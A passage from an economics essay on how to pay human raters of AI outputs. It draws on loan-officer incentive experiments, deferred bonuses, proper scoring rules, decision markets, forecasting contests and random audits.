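A worker who dislikes risk would rather have smaller payments on more dates and for a wider range of outcomes. In this case the standard for earning a payment rises over time, so a record that earns some money in week 8 may earn nothing in week 32. Most raters probably dislike risk, since many depend on this income. A few instalments, for example in weeks 8, 16 and 32, would suit them better than a single large bonus. Even this suggestion goes beyond the model, which leaves out regular expenses such as rent. The model can inform when to pay raters' bonuses, but it gives no reason to replace their weekly wages.

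### When a longer wait reduces care

A company that sets its own payment date can look for the cheapest one. The results can differ when a regulator sets the delay, as has happened with bankers' bonuses. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) models a bank employee with two tasks. One is to bring in business, which the bank can see at once. The other is diligence, such as checking borrowers properly, which reduces the risk of a bad event later. The bank can pay for new business immediately, pay a later bonus if nothing has gone wrong, or do both.

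If new business is hard to get, a bank may pay employees a large immediate bonus for bringing it in, regardless of how it turns out. In that case, a rule against early bonuses increases diligence. Since the bonus has to be delayed anyway, the bank also makes it depend on the outcome, which gives employees a reason to be careful.

If new business is easy to get, the bank pays only the later bonus, on the date that suits it best. A rule that pushes this date back makes additional diligence more expensive for the bank, so the bank asks for less of it. With even longer delays, diligence starts to rise again, because such a late bonus must be very large to get the employee to bring in any business at all. But when new business is easy enough to get, diligence never returns to its level without the rule.

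An AI developer that buys ratings through a vendor is in a similar position to the regulator. The number of finished ratings corresponds to new business, and the search for later problems to diligence. If the vendor pays weekly bonuses for volume, the developer could improve the ratings by requiring the vendor to hold those bonuses until the outcomes are known. If the vendor already pays for outcomes after 16 weeks, requiring it to wait a year could lead it to accept less careful work. The developer would find this hard to detect, since it wanted outcome-based pay because the work is hard to check.

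*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) presents a later model in which very long mandatory delays always reduce effort, and moderate delays reliably increase it only if the employee has good alternatives elsewhere. By analogy, a developer could more safely impose a moderate pay delay on specialists, such as lawyers and experienced programmers, than on workers with few other options.

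### Loan officers paid three months late

These models assume that impatience weakens a bonus. Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested this in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* with 206 loan officers from commercial banks in India. The median officer was 35 and had ten years of experience. In each session, which lasted about an hour, an officer judged six real applications for unsecured small business loans of $3,000 to $10,000. The applications came from a large lender that had already processed them. In every session, four of the six loans had performed well, one had gone bad, and the lender had turned one down. The officers didn't know these proportions. They made more than 14,000 decisions.

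The researchers randomly assigned a pay contract for each session. The amounts below are in rupees per application. The median officer earned about 125 rupees ($2.50) an hour at the time. The last column, calculated from these amounts, shows how likely repayment has to be before approval pays better than refusal.

| Contract | Approved, loan performs | Approved, loan defaults | Declined | Approval pays if the chance of repayment is above |
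|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| High-powered | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% |
| Origination bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Officers also received 100 rupees for turning up. In about half the sessions, they had to pay for information. They started with 108 rupees, could read two sections of each file for free, and paid 3 rupees for each further section, such as the balance sheet or the site visit report. They kept whatever they didn't spend. Their spending gave the researchers a direct measure of effort, which employers normally can't observe.

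With immediate pay, officers on the high-powered contract studied the files more closely and were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan than under the baseline contract. After adjustment for differences between individual officers and files, this gap shrank to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. The loans they approved earned the lender $149 to $176 more each, or about 3% of the median loan. The origination bonus raised approvals by about 8 points.

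In 369 sessions, the officers had to wait 90 days for their pay. The lender already knew how its loans had turned out, so the researchers could calculate the pay immediately in every session and delay only the payment. In a live scheme the outcomes are also known late, so a company normally can't tell how much of the damage comes from the late payment alone.

Paying late greatly reduced effort. When the high-powered contract paid immediately, officers bought 1.225 more sections per file than under the baseline contract. When it paid 90 days later, they bought 0.454 fewer. After adjusting for individual officers and files, they bought 0.794 more with immediate pay and 0.034 more with late pay. Cole and colleagues describe this measure as sections bought in their text but as money spent in their table, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. With or without these adjustments,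 the gap between immediate and late pay is statistically significant, and the delay cancels the benefit of the stronger contract.

Cole and colleagues put the decline at 5 to 14% across their measures of effort. This sounds milder because officers read several sections of each file under any contract. For a company considering a bonus, the more relevant comparison is with the extra effort the bonus was meant to produce, almost all of which was lost.

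The effect on profit was weaker. Loans approved under the high-powered contract earned the lender about $100 less each when pay was deferred, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Loans approved under the baseline contract earned $144 less, which is on the edge of statistical significance. Delay also seemed to weaken the bad incentive in the origination bonus, as officers on that contract approved loans that were about $111 more profitable when the bonus was deferred (p = 0.10).

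Ordinary impatience can't easily explain such a large drop in effort. Under the baseline contract, a correct decision paid 10 rupees more than a wrong one. Under the high-powered contract, it paid 50 rupees more if the loan was good and 100 more if it was bad. If officers respond only to the present value of these differences, they would have to value a rupee due in 90 days at 10–20% of a rupee today for their effort to fall to the baseline level, far below the median of 65% in the Twin-2K-500 survey.

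Part of the explanation may be that the real stakes were smaller than they looked, since an officer's bonus for a session couldn't fall below zero. The estimates are also imprecise, so the late bonus may still have had some positive effect. Cole and colleagues point out that people who can't borrow, or who expect to leave their employer before the payment date, will discount late pay heavily even if they are patient. Both conditions are common among AI raters. Officers may also have doubted that the researchers would come back with the money. The experiment can't separate these reasons, but a company would have to deal with all of them.

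### Money that the officer could lose

With a clawback, the company pays first and takes the money back if the outcome is bad. In their 2015 model, Hoffmann and colleagues treat this as equivalent to deferral as long as the employee can't spend the money until the clawback expires. If the employee can spend it, the company has to get it back from someone who may no longer have it. Raters are often freelancers and may leave after one project, so in practice a clawback would have to be a locked account. An impatient rater would have little reason to prefer a locked account to a promise of later payment, except that the account might be easier to trust.

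Cole and colleagues tested the threat of a loss without the delay. In 163 sessions under the high-powered contract, officers started with an extra 200 rupees that they could lose through bad decisions. This covered the worst possible result, approving both bad loans and declining all four good ones. According to the theory, officers with more to lose should work harder. They bought more information, an increase of 1.9 over the baseline instead of 1.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. The profit per approved loan hardly changed.

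The officers also approved loans with lower average ratings, whereas the threat of a loss should have led them to approve loans with higher ones. The experiment provides no evidence that a company would gain much by taking on the legal and practical difficulties of clawbacks. But 978 decisions is a small sample for detecting a moderate effect, and the officers all had jobs and reputations outside the experiment that already gave them reasons to be careful.

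### Side effects and impatient officers

The officers also scored each applicant's credit quality from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that these scores would not affect their pay and that session staff would never look at the scores. Even so, officers on the origination bonus gave scores about 0.15 standard deviations higher. They may have searched less and found fewer warning signs, wanted to avoid approving loans they had scored badly, or talked themselves into believing the loans were good.

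This effect would matter for AI raters, who often give scores or written reasons along with their choice. If the bonus influenced both the paid choice and the unpaid scores, a developer couldn't use the scores as an independent check on the choice. However, the effect disappeared when Cole and colleagues adjusted for individual officers and files, so it may only reflect which officers happened to get which contract.

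Their result on impatience is even less certain. They report that officers in the top tenth for impatience were 16% more likely than average to approve a bad loan. But in the same sentence they write that risk-averse officers approved more bad loans and that "the opposite is true" for impatient ones, so at least one of these statements must be wrong. Only 74 officers took the impatience test, so the top tenth was about eight people. They did not publish the comparison that would be most useful for deferred bonuses, which is whether the 90-day delay had a larger effect on impatient officers than on patient ones.

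### Pay for volume in a real bank

No borrower received any money in the experiment. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies a pay change at one of the largest banks in the United States. In 2005 the bank moved about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of the decision.

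The officers on the new contract made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. They received no more applications than before, so they must have approved applications they would previously have refused. Defaults rose by 24%, even though the approved borrowers looked no worse on paper. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers disregarded unfavorable information that doesn't show up in a credit score, such as a bad impression from an interview.

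The bank's loan officers lost their eligibility for the bonus if a review after approval found fault with more than 5% of their loans. This check didn't prevent the increase in defaults, perhaps because reviewers couldn't see what an officer had left out of the file. Reviewers of AI ratings face a similar difficulty.

The bank assigned officers to the two groups by the computer system that handled their payroll, a leftover from a merger, rather than at random. But the groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions in the year before, so the comparison is fairly convincing. An earlier draft, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013), adds that the bank calculated the bonus every month and that officers approved more loans in the second half of the month, when an additional loan earned them more. The bank had planned to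 extend the scheme to everyone in 2006 but went back to fixed salaries because of the poor results.

This study shows what can happen when pay rewards an immediate result and ignores a later one. The bank never tried a deferred bonus, so the study doesn't show that one would have prevented the defaults. The Indian experiment suggests that a bonus for repaid loans would have improved decisions if the bank could have paid it immediately, but a bank can't know right away whether a new loan will be repaid.

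### From loan files to AI outputs

Loan officers are a good comparison for AI raters. The officers in India judged each applicant from a file, without meeting them, and could easily skip the pages that would have revealed a problem. Their employer couldn't see how hard they had looked. A code reviewer deciding whether to trace every database connection is in much the same situation. It is therefore reasonable to expect that raters, too, will search less for hidden problems when the bonus for finding them comes months later.

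At measured discount rates, a late payment date would mainly affect q, the share of later costs that raters notice. As in the earlier calculation, it would barely change how much weight raters give to costs they already know about. A bonus paid after 90 days might still lead raters to take a known six-week risk seriously without making them look for an unknown one. Cole and colleagues' results can't confirm this. They report that officers on the high-powered contract avoided loans that their colleagues disagreed about, whether the pay was late or not, but so did officers on the origination bonus, who had no financial reason to avoid them.

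The experiment also can't show how a bonus changes the weight given to early costs compared with late ones. The researchers didn't vary when the defaults occurred, and more than 90% of defaults on these loans came within the first five months. So the experiment provides evidence about effort but doesn't estimate k or any other measure of discounting.

Lending also has a much clearer outcome. A borrower either falls 60 days behind or doesn't, and the loan exists because an officer approved it. A chatbot's answer may have no visible result at all, and many of the outputs that people rate for training never reach a user. Bad loans were also common in the experiment. Every six files included one loan that had defaulted and one application that the lender had refused, so an officer who looked for problems could expect to find them regularly. If only one output in 200 causes serious harm, a careful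 review can raise the chance of a good outcome by at most half a percentage point. With the other numbers from the example, the smallest bonus would then be $125 per rating.

The Indian loan officers' contracts suggest one improvement for raters. Under the baseline contract, an officer earned 10 rupees for declining a loan, although nobody would learn whether it would have been repaid. A company could likewise let raters reject both outputs for a fixed amount, paid on the same date as the bonus. If raters earned $12.50 for picking an output that turned out well and $10 for rejecting both, a rater who wanted to maximize expected pay would pick an output only if its chance of turning out well was above 80%. Without this option, a rater comparing two code patches that will probably both crash still has to choose one.

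Old outputs with known outcomes would speed up a trial, and they could also speed up regular bonuses. A company could mix last year's patches in with new ones and pay the bonus on the old patches within a week. Raters who couldn't tell old patches from new ones would have a reason to examine every patch carefully. But they may well learn to recognize the old ones, and patches written by last year's model may not contain the kinds of mistakes the current model makes.

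## Paying raters for forecasts of what will happen

A company can pay raters for predicting how an output will turn out, instead of paying them a deferred bonus if it turns out well. The rater states a probability, such as a 30% chance that patch A will need repair within 90 days, and the company pays more the closer the forecast is to what happened. A rater given two bad patches can then earn as much for an accurate forecast as a rater given two good ones. The developer, rather than the rater, decides how much a later failure should count.

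### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

Let r be the reported chance that a patch needs repair, and let x be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, which Brier published in 1950, the company pays

K × [1 − (x − r)²]

where K is the most a rater can earn from one forecast. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, traces such formulas to weather forecasting. Let q now stand for the chance of repair that the rater really believes in. The rater's expected pay, as a share of K, is

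q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The report r appears only in the last term, which lowers expected pay unless r = q, so raters maximize their expected pay by reporting honestly. The table shows the rule with K = $10.

| Reported chance of repair | Pay if the patch needs repair | Pay if it doesn't | Expected pay if the rater believes 10% | Expected pay if the rater believes 30% |
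|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $10.00 | $9.00 | $7.00 |
| 10% | $1.90 | $9.90 | **$9.10** | $7.50 |
| 20% | $3.60 | $9.60 | $9.00 | $7.80 |
| 30% | $5.10 | $9.10 | $8.70 | **$7.90** |
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |

A rater loses very little by being slightly wrong, so careful work is expensive to buy. Someone who believes 10% and says 20% gives up ten cents in expected pay. Suppose half of all patches have a flaw like patch A's and fail 30% of the time, while the other half fail 5% of the time. A quick rater can't tell them apart and says 17.5% for each. A careful rater can, which raises expected pay by 0.125² of K, or about 1.6%. If the extra care costs the rater 50 cents, and the rater values a dollar on the payment date at 80 cents, as in the earlier example, K has to be at least $40 to make the care worthwhile. At $40, the company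 would pay an average of about $35 per forecast.

The company could pay much less by subtracting an amount that depends only on the outcome, since this doesn't change a rater's best report. If raters can report at most a 50% chance of failure, the company can subtract $30 whenever the patch holds, and no payment falls below zero. The average bill drops to about $10. But a rater who has reported 30% now earns $20.40 if the patch fails and $6.40 if it holds, which gives the rater a reason not to mention a problem that the team could still fix.

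The logarithmic rule pays a + b ln(r) if the patch needs repair and a + b ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Honest reports still maximize expected pay, but confident mistakes cost the rater more. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares the two rules by the gap between the scores for the two outcomes. Under the quadratic rule, this gap changes at a constant rate as the report rises, while under the logarithmic rule it changes slowly near 50% and very quickly near 0% and 100%. That sensitivity near 0% makes the logarithmic rule useful for rare failures. If the two rules are scaled so that expected pay varies over the same range, a rater who believes 2% and reports 1% loses 0.1 cents of expected pay under the $10 quadratic rule and 1.4 cents under the logarithmic one.

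However, a rater who reports 0% for a patch that then fails would owe an infinite amount. Because of limited liability, the company would have to restrict reports to a range such as 1% to 99%, and set the constant *a* high enough that the worst score pays zero. On the same scale, a rater who believes 10% would then expect $15.44 instead of $9.10.

### From two forecasts to one preference

To train a reward model, the developer still needs to know which output is better. The developer can work this out from the forecasts by choosing A over B if

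v_A − v_B > Σ W(t) × [q_A(t) − q_B(t)] × c

Here v is the visible benefit, c is the cost of a failure, and q(t) is the forecast chance that the failure happens in period t, such as the first month or the following two months. W(t) is the weight the developer gives to a cost in that period.

In the two-patch example, A's extra readability is worth $70, a server failure costs $400, and an honest rater puts the chance of failure at 30% for A and 5% for B. With W = 1, A's extra risk counts as $100 and B wins, but with W = 0.6, it counts as $60 and A wins. The developer can record the winner as an ordinary comparison, or turn the difference into a probability with the choice model used earlier. Anyone can inspect and dispute W, whereas the weight in an ordinary rating is hidden in the rater's judgment.

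If the forecasts are accurate, the discounting measured in the resulting preferences equals the developer's W, however impatient the rater is. The developer doesn't need to know the rater's own discount function, which it would need to set a penalty correctly. Harms that occur after the last forecast period get no weight, so the developer has to ask about every period it cares about. But paying for forecasts avoids the main danger of a bonus on net results, which is increasing the weight on visible benefits.

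As in ordinary ratings, overlooked flaws can still look like discounting, but the developer can now detect them by checking how often patches with a given forecast failed. Pricing every kind of harm, as the formula requires, is harder. A software team can estimate what a server failure costs, but few people would agree on a price for career advice that somebody regrets.

### When the money arrives

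If the company pays every score on the same date, the rater's discount D(T) multiplies the whole expected payment. The rater's best report is still q, but the reward for effort shrinks, so the company has to raise K. In the example above, K would rise from $40 to about $49 if the rater valued a dollar on the payment date at 65 cents instead of 80.

It may seem kinder to pay each rater as soon as the outcome is known. But a failure can become known on any day, while the company can only confirm that there was no failure when the outcome window closes. A rater who discounts later pay will then care more about being right if the patch fails. Let d1 be today's value of a dollar paid when the failure appears, and d0 the value of a dollar paid at the end of the window. The rater now minimizes

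q × d1 × (1 − r)² + (1 − q) × d0 × r²

and the best report becomes

r = q·d1 / (q·d1 + (1 − q)·d0)

Suppose the rater believes there is a 10% chance of failure, that any failure would come after about a week (d1 = 0.98), and that the window closes on day 90 (d0 = 0.80). The rater's best report is 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.72), or 12%. The logarithmic rule gives the same answer. Only the ratio of d1 to d0 matters, so the β of a beta-delta discounter cancels out, and the week-by-week decline is what distorts the report. Someone with the median discount rate in the Twin-2K-500 survey who believes there is a 10% chance of a failure in week two would report 14%.

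This bias would distort measured discounting. With the first set of numbers, an honest forecast of 30% for patch A becomes 34%, and an honest forecast of 5% for patch B becomes 6%. The extra risk of A then counts as $113 instead of $100. If the same failure came just before day 90, d1 and d0 would be nearly equal and the risk would count as $100. Later failures would therefore seem to be discounted in the preferences, even though the developer had set W = 1 throughout.

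Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, derive the same result and extend it to forecasts of when something will happen. If a patch is sure to fail within 90 days, and is equally likely to fail on any day, a forecaster with that median discount rate should put the chance of failure by day 45 at 55% instead of 50%. The bias reverses when an event can be ruled out early but not confirmed early. For example, an impatient rater reports too low a chance that a patch will last 90 days without repair.

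Hoga and Lehmann then looked for this pattern on Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards reputation points soon after an outcome is known. They compared 775 questions that could only be settled on a scheduled date, such as who would win an election, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When the 202 forecasters said 25%, the scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and the others 17.1%. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's answers across the two kinds of question.

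The gap is in the direction the theory predicts, but it seems too large for impatience alone to explain. According to the formula, forecasters who believed the probability was 17.1% would report 25% only if they valued points earned at the time of the event about 1.6 times as much as points earned at the deadline. People may also overestimate how often things change before a deadline. Raters would be paid in money, which they may discount differently from points.

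If the company pays on the same date whether or not a failure occurs, raters have no incentive to exaggerate, whatever their discount rates. The company can still tell a rater about a failure in week two, as long as it waits until day 90 to pay. It should delay other rewards too, because offering raters new work as soon as a failure proves them right would bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Hoga and Lehmann also mention an older problem, the forecaster's dilemma, in which people look back at forecasts only after a disaster. A company that did this would come to think highly of raters who always predict disaster.

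### The output that nobody uses

The team sees only what happens to the patch it installs, so it can check only one of the two forecasts. If it pays only for that forecast, the rater can gain by influencing which patch the team installs.

Suppose patch A's readability now makes it worth $150 more to the team, which outweighs its $100 in extra risk. An honest rater reports 30% for A and 5% for B. The team installs A, and the rater expects $7.90 under the $10 quadratic rule. If the rater instead reports 50% for A, its extra risk appears to be worth $180. The team then installs B, and the rater expects $9.53 for an honest forecast of 5%. The false forecast earns the rater an extra $1.63 and costs the team $50. The team will never find out, because nobody runs patch A. Since the quadratic rule pays most for outcomes that are easy to predict, raters would steer the team towards predictable outputs,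 even when other outputs are better.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, credit Othman and Sandholm with first pointing out this flaw. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each possible action and a company then chooses one. Chen and colleagues prove that payments in such a market can make forecasts of every action honest only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts agree about action B but disagree about action A. If the company never tries A, both experts will earn the same from any given report, so no payment rule can make both of them tell the truth.

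The company can fix this by choosing at random, with the odds heavily in favor of the output that looks better, and dividing the score for the chosen output by the probability of choosing it. If the team installs the worse-looking patch 5% of the time, it divides the score for that patch by 0.05 and the score for the other by 0.95. A score that counts one time in 20 but is worth 20 times as much has the same expected value as one that always counts. In the example, an honest rater expects $7.90 + $9.53 = $17.43 whichever patch the team prefers, so the rater can no longer gain by steering the team's choice.

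Installing the worse patch 5% of the time costs the team an average of $2.50 per pair and turns the rater's pay into a gamble with a top prize of $200. If the team cuts the chance to 1%, the average cost falls to 50 cents but the top prize rises to $1,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same trade-off and suggests basing the decision on forecasts of a proxy instead.

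Choosing between outputs at random is much harder to accept when the worse one could hurt someone. A developer can't give a patient advice that a rater considers dangerous just to see whether the rater was right. The developer could choose at random only when both outputs look tolerable, but a rater could then prevent any check on a forecast by calling one of the outputs dangerous. For code, the team could run the rejected patch on a copy of the server with artificial traffic. This safely reveals the outcomes of both patches, but only for failures that the copy can reproduce.

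Chen and colleagues also offer a way to avoid random choice. The company asks a single expert to recommend one action and pays according to the result, for instance with a share of the profit. This is similar to the deferred bonus, and the company can also ask for a forecast. Suppose the team cares only about whether the patch holds. It asks the rater to recommend a patch and state the chance s that it will hold. It then pays the $10 quadratic score, plus another $10 if the patch holds. An honest rater expects $10 × (1 + s²), which is $19.03 for patch B and $14.90 for patch A. The rater therefore does best by recommending the safer patch and reporting its chance of holding truthfully. But the team gets no forecast for the rejected patch, so it can't recompute the preference later with a different weight on delayed costs.

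Using several raters may also help. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain technical conditions, a company can always take the best-looking option if people report at the same time without seeing one another's answers. No one then knows for sure which option the company will take, so each forecast might count. This is fairly practical because developers often collect several ratings of the same pair, but a rater who can predict colleagues' answers could still guess the result.

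Raters may have other reasons to care about the decision. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent who gains both from an accurate forecast and from the approval that the forecast triggers. It shows that honest reporting is generally unprofitable under the approval rule that would be best for the decision. A simple cut-off can still approve the right cases, even if it doesn't produce honest probabilities. A rater whose vendor earns more when the client accepts an output would be in a similar position to that agent. A developer that needs honest probabilities to combine with W should keep raters from gaining from the decision.

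### How people respond to scoring rules

The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that raters care only about average pay. Raters who dislike risk have a reason to move their reports towards 50%, where the quadratic rule pays $7.50 whatever happens. For example, if a rater's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, which is quite strong risk aversion, a rater who believes an event has a 10% chance would report about 17%.

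*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) proposes a payment rule that should make honesty optimal for forecasters whatever their attitude to risk. A forecaster wins a fixed prize if the forecast error is smaller than a randomly drawn number, so a more accurate forecast raises the chance of winning but not the size of the prize. Both cautious people and risk-takers prefer a higher chance of the same prize.

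Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this on students in Pittsburgh. They told each student the chance that a red urn had been selected rather than a blue one, for example 3 in 10, and then asked the student to report that chance. Students had the best chance of winning $8 if they repeated the number they had been given. The researchers told all of them that honest reporting was the best strategy, but showed only some of them exactly how each report would affect their chances of winning.

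Among students who saw these details, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% among those who didn't. When the true chance wasn't 50%, the figures were 52.8% and 20.3%, and more than half of the false reports from students who saw the details lay between the true chance and 50%. A third group received a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any report, and 32.5% of their reports were still false. The quadratic rule did no better in an online version, where 39.2% of reports were false when students saw the details and 25.6% when they didn't.

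Danz and colleagues found no link between these errors and students' attitudes to risk, under either rule. A likelier explanation is that hedging looks attractive. Someone who is 99% sure can report 89% and raise the chance of winning in the unlikely case from 2% to 21%, while lowering it in the likely case by only about one percentage point. This reduces the overall chance of winning, but only slightly.

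This pull towards the center could distort the weight given to delayed costs as much as impatience does. Danz and colleagues estimate that it moved reports 29% of the way to 50% when the true chance was 20% or 80%, and 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. If raters behaved like this, and the pull were at least as strong at 5% as at 20%, they would report a 30% belief about patch A as 33% and a 5% belief about patch B as at least 18%. The gap would shrink from 25 points to 15, so the developer would count the extra risk as $60 and wrongly pick A. Anyone measuring discounting would find a weight of 0.60 on the later failure, even though neither the rater nor the developer had discounted it.

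A developer could try to correct the reports afterwards, but a correction for the average rater would distort honest raters' answers. Danz and colleagues ran into this problem when they repeated a well-known study of confidence. Among students who didn't see the payment details, men were 15 points more confident than women of winning a contest, after allowing for performance. Among students who saw the details, the gap was 4 points and could easily have been chance. The researchers could reproduce the smaller gap by shifting the first group's answers toward the center, but they couldn't recover the larger gap from the second group's answers.

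Telling raters that honesty pays best and leaving out the formula would be a limited fix, because they would learn from their pay. When Danz and colleagues showed students their chance of winning after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Only one of the 60 students in the experiment who could ask for the details afterwards did so, but withholding the terms of people's pay is hard to defend when they depend on the money. A brief description of the procedure without the numbers worked fairly well, with 24.5% false reports.

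Danz and colleagues suggest asking simpler questions with starker rewards. A developer might let the rater choose between $1 for certain and $10 if the patch needs repair. A rater who wants to maximize expected pay will take the bet only if they think the chance of repair is above 10%. This choice is much easier to understand than a squared error, and it may be enough when the developer only needs to know which outputs are too risky. To combine forecasts with a weight on later costs, the developer would need to ask several such questions with different cut-offs.

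Paying for accuracy may also not be worth the trouble. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a research blog, describes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which such schemes didn't always produce better answers than simply asking. But participants in experiments of this kind already have all the information they need. Raters have to search for the flaw before they can estimate its consequences, and the reason to pay them is to make them search. Danz and colleagues did include harder questions, in which students had to update the chance after seeing balls drawn from the urn, but these students still had nothing to search for. The payment details pulled their answers to those questions towards the center as well.

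Recent studies with AI come close to paying raters for forecasts. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged an AI assistant's answers, and the researchers planned to have another AI imitate the participants' methods a month or two later. The researchers told some participants that if this raised accuracy by at least 10%, they would join a pool the researchers hoped to invite to more exclusive studies. This rewards useful judgments after a delay, but it depends on passing a threshold rather than on stating an honest probability.

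Two other studies paid for beliefs that the researchers could check without waiting. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) offered $1.50 for correctly guessing how many of an AI adviser's five answers were right. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) paid up to $3 according to the confidence people stated in their answers, using a scheme based on work by Danz and colleagues. Of its 588 participants, 545 served as a comparison for language models and did not rate AI outputs. Neither study can show how people forecast a failure weeks away, or whether they look harder for one.

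### Prizes for the best forecaster

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that a contest with one prize for the most accurate forecaster can remove the incentive to forecast honestly, even if the organizers score every forecast with a proper rule. A company may still prefer to give its most accurate rater one large prize, because it has fewer payments to make and a big prize attracts more attention than small sums for everyone.

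In their example, two forecasters believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By reporting more than 90% instead, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, which they consider 80% likely. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results described using a similar strategy. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

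When failures are rare, a contest would reward raters who ignore the risk. Suppose that 100 raters forecast the same 20 patches, each of which has an independent 5% chance of failing. There is a 36% chance that none of them fails. If none does, a rater who said 0% for every patch gets a perfect score and beats everyone who honestly said 5%. An honest rater of average skill has about a 1% chance of winning. If most raters worked this out, few forecasts would show any risk of later failure. Mercor's weekly bonuses for top performers on some of its projects would create the same temptation if Mercor based them on forecasts.

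Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning a single event is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so they maximize their chance of winning by maximizing their own expected score, which means forecasting honestly. However, luck matters far more than skill. If the forecasters who said 80% and 90% compete under this rule and the event happens, their chances of winning are 48.5% and 51.5%.

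The organizers can reward skill more reliably by holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. The method guarantees honest forecasts only if the forecasters also treat the events as independent. Patches written by the same model often share the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence about a rater's skill than a handful of unrelated ones.

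## Payments based on audits of a sample

To pay deferred bonuses or score forecasts, a company has to follow up every output it uses. An audit scheme costs less because the company checks only a small random share of the ratings after raters submit them, using a long follow-up or an expert's investigation. It bases part of the raters' pay on the results. Since raters can't tell which ratings the company will check, they have a reason to be careful with all of them.

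### The stake that makes care worthwhile

Let p be the chance that the company audits a rating, and let e be what careful work costs the rater. Let y_H be the pay that a careful rater can expect from an audit and y_L the pay that a careless one can expect, both at their value on the day of the rating. Careful work is worthwhile if

p × (y_H − y_L) ≥ e

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) derives this condition for students who grade one another's essays. The smallest audit probability that satisfies it is e / (y_H − y_L), so a company that doubles the stake, y_H − y_L, can halve the number of audits.

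In the two-patch example, careful review costs the rater 50 cents and changes the choice in one pair out of five. If an expert can always tell whether the rater picked the better patch, a careful rater passes every audit and a quick one passes 80%. If the company audits 2% of ratings and pays soon afterwards, it has to offer $125 for each audit passed, because 0.02 × 0.20 × $125 = $0.50.

The company could instead wait eight weeks to see whether the server fails. Careful review raises the chance of a good outcome by only 5 percentage points, and the rater values a dollar paid in eight weeks at 80 cents today, so the payment for a good outcome rises to $625.

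Bonuses cost the company an average of $2.50 per rating with expert audits and $11.25 with eight-week follow-ups, the same as with a deferred bonus on every rating. Expert audits need smaller bonuses because an expert can recognize a bad choice even when the server doesn't fail. Auditing only a fraction p of ratings reduces the cost of checking but not the average cost of bonuses, because each payment has to grow by a factor of 1/p. If an investigation costs $200, auditing 2% of ratings costs an average of $4 per rating, compared with $200 for auditing all of them.

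In general, if a rating would earn y when the company checks everything, the company can audit each rating with probability p, pay y/p for those it audits, and pay nothing extra for the rest. The expected payment is still y. Heavy fines would allow rare audits without large payments, but limited liability rules out such fines.

### Twenty audits in 1,000 ratings

Scaled payments make a rater's income much less predictable. Suppose auditors score ratings from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.04, and the company audits 2% of ratings. It pays 50y units for an audited rating with score y and nothing for any other rating. The mean payment per rating is 0.8 units, and the mean squared payment is (0.8² + 0.04) / 0.02 = 34, so the variance is 34 − 0.8² = 33.36. Over 1,000 independent ratings, the rater earns 800 units on average, with a standard deviation of √33,360 ≈ 183. If the company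 audited every rating and paid y units for each, the average would still be 800, but the standard deviation would be about 6.

Most of this risk arises because some raters happen, by chance, to get 15 audits and others 25. The company can remove that part by auditing exactly 20 of each rater's ratings and paying 1,000 times their average score. This reduces the spread from 183 units to 45, and each rating still has a 2% chance of an audit. The company has to choose the 20 after the last rating comes in, or a rater who had already seen 20 audits could stop trying.

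| Share audited | Spread of pay if each rating has its own chance of an audit | Spread of pay if the number of audits is fixed | Cost of the audits at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±260 | ±63 | $2,000 |
| 2% | ±183 | ±45 | $4,000 |
| 5% | ±114 | ±28 | $10,000 |
| 10% | ±78 | ±20 | $20,000 |
| 100% | ±6 | ±6 | $200,000 |

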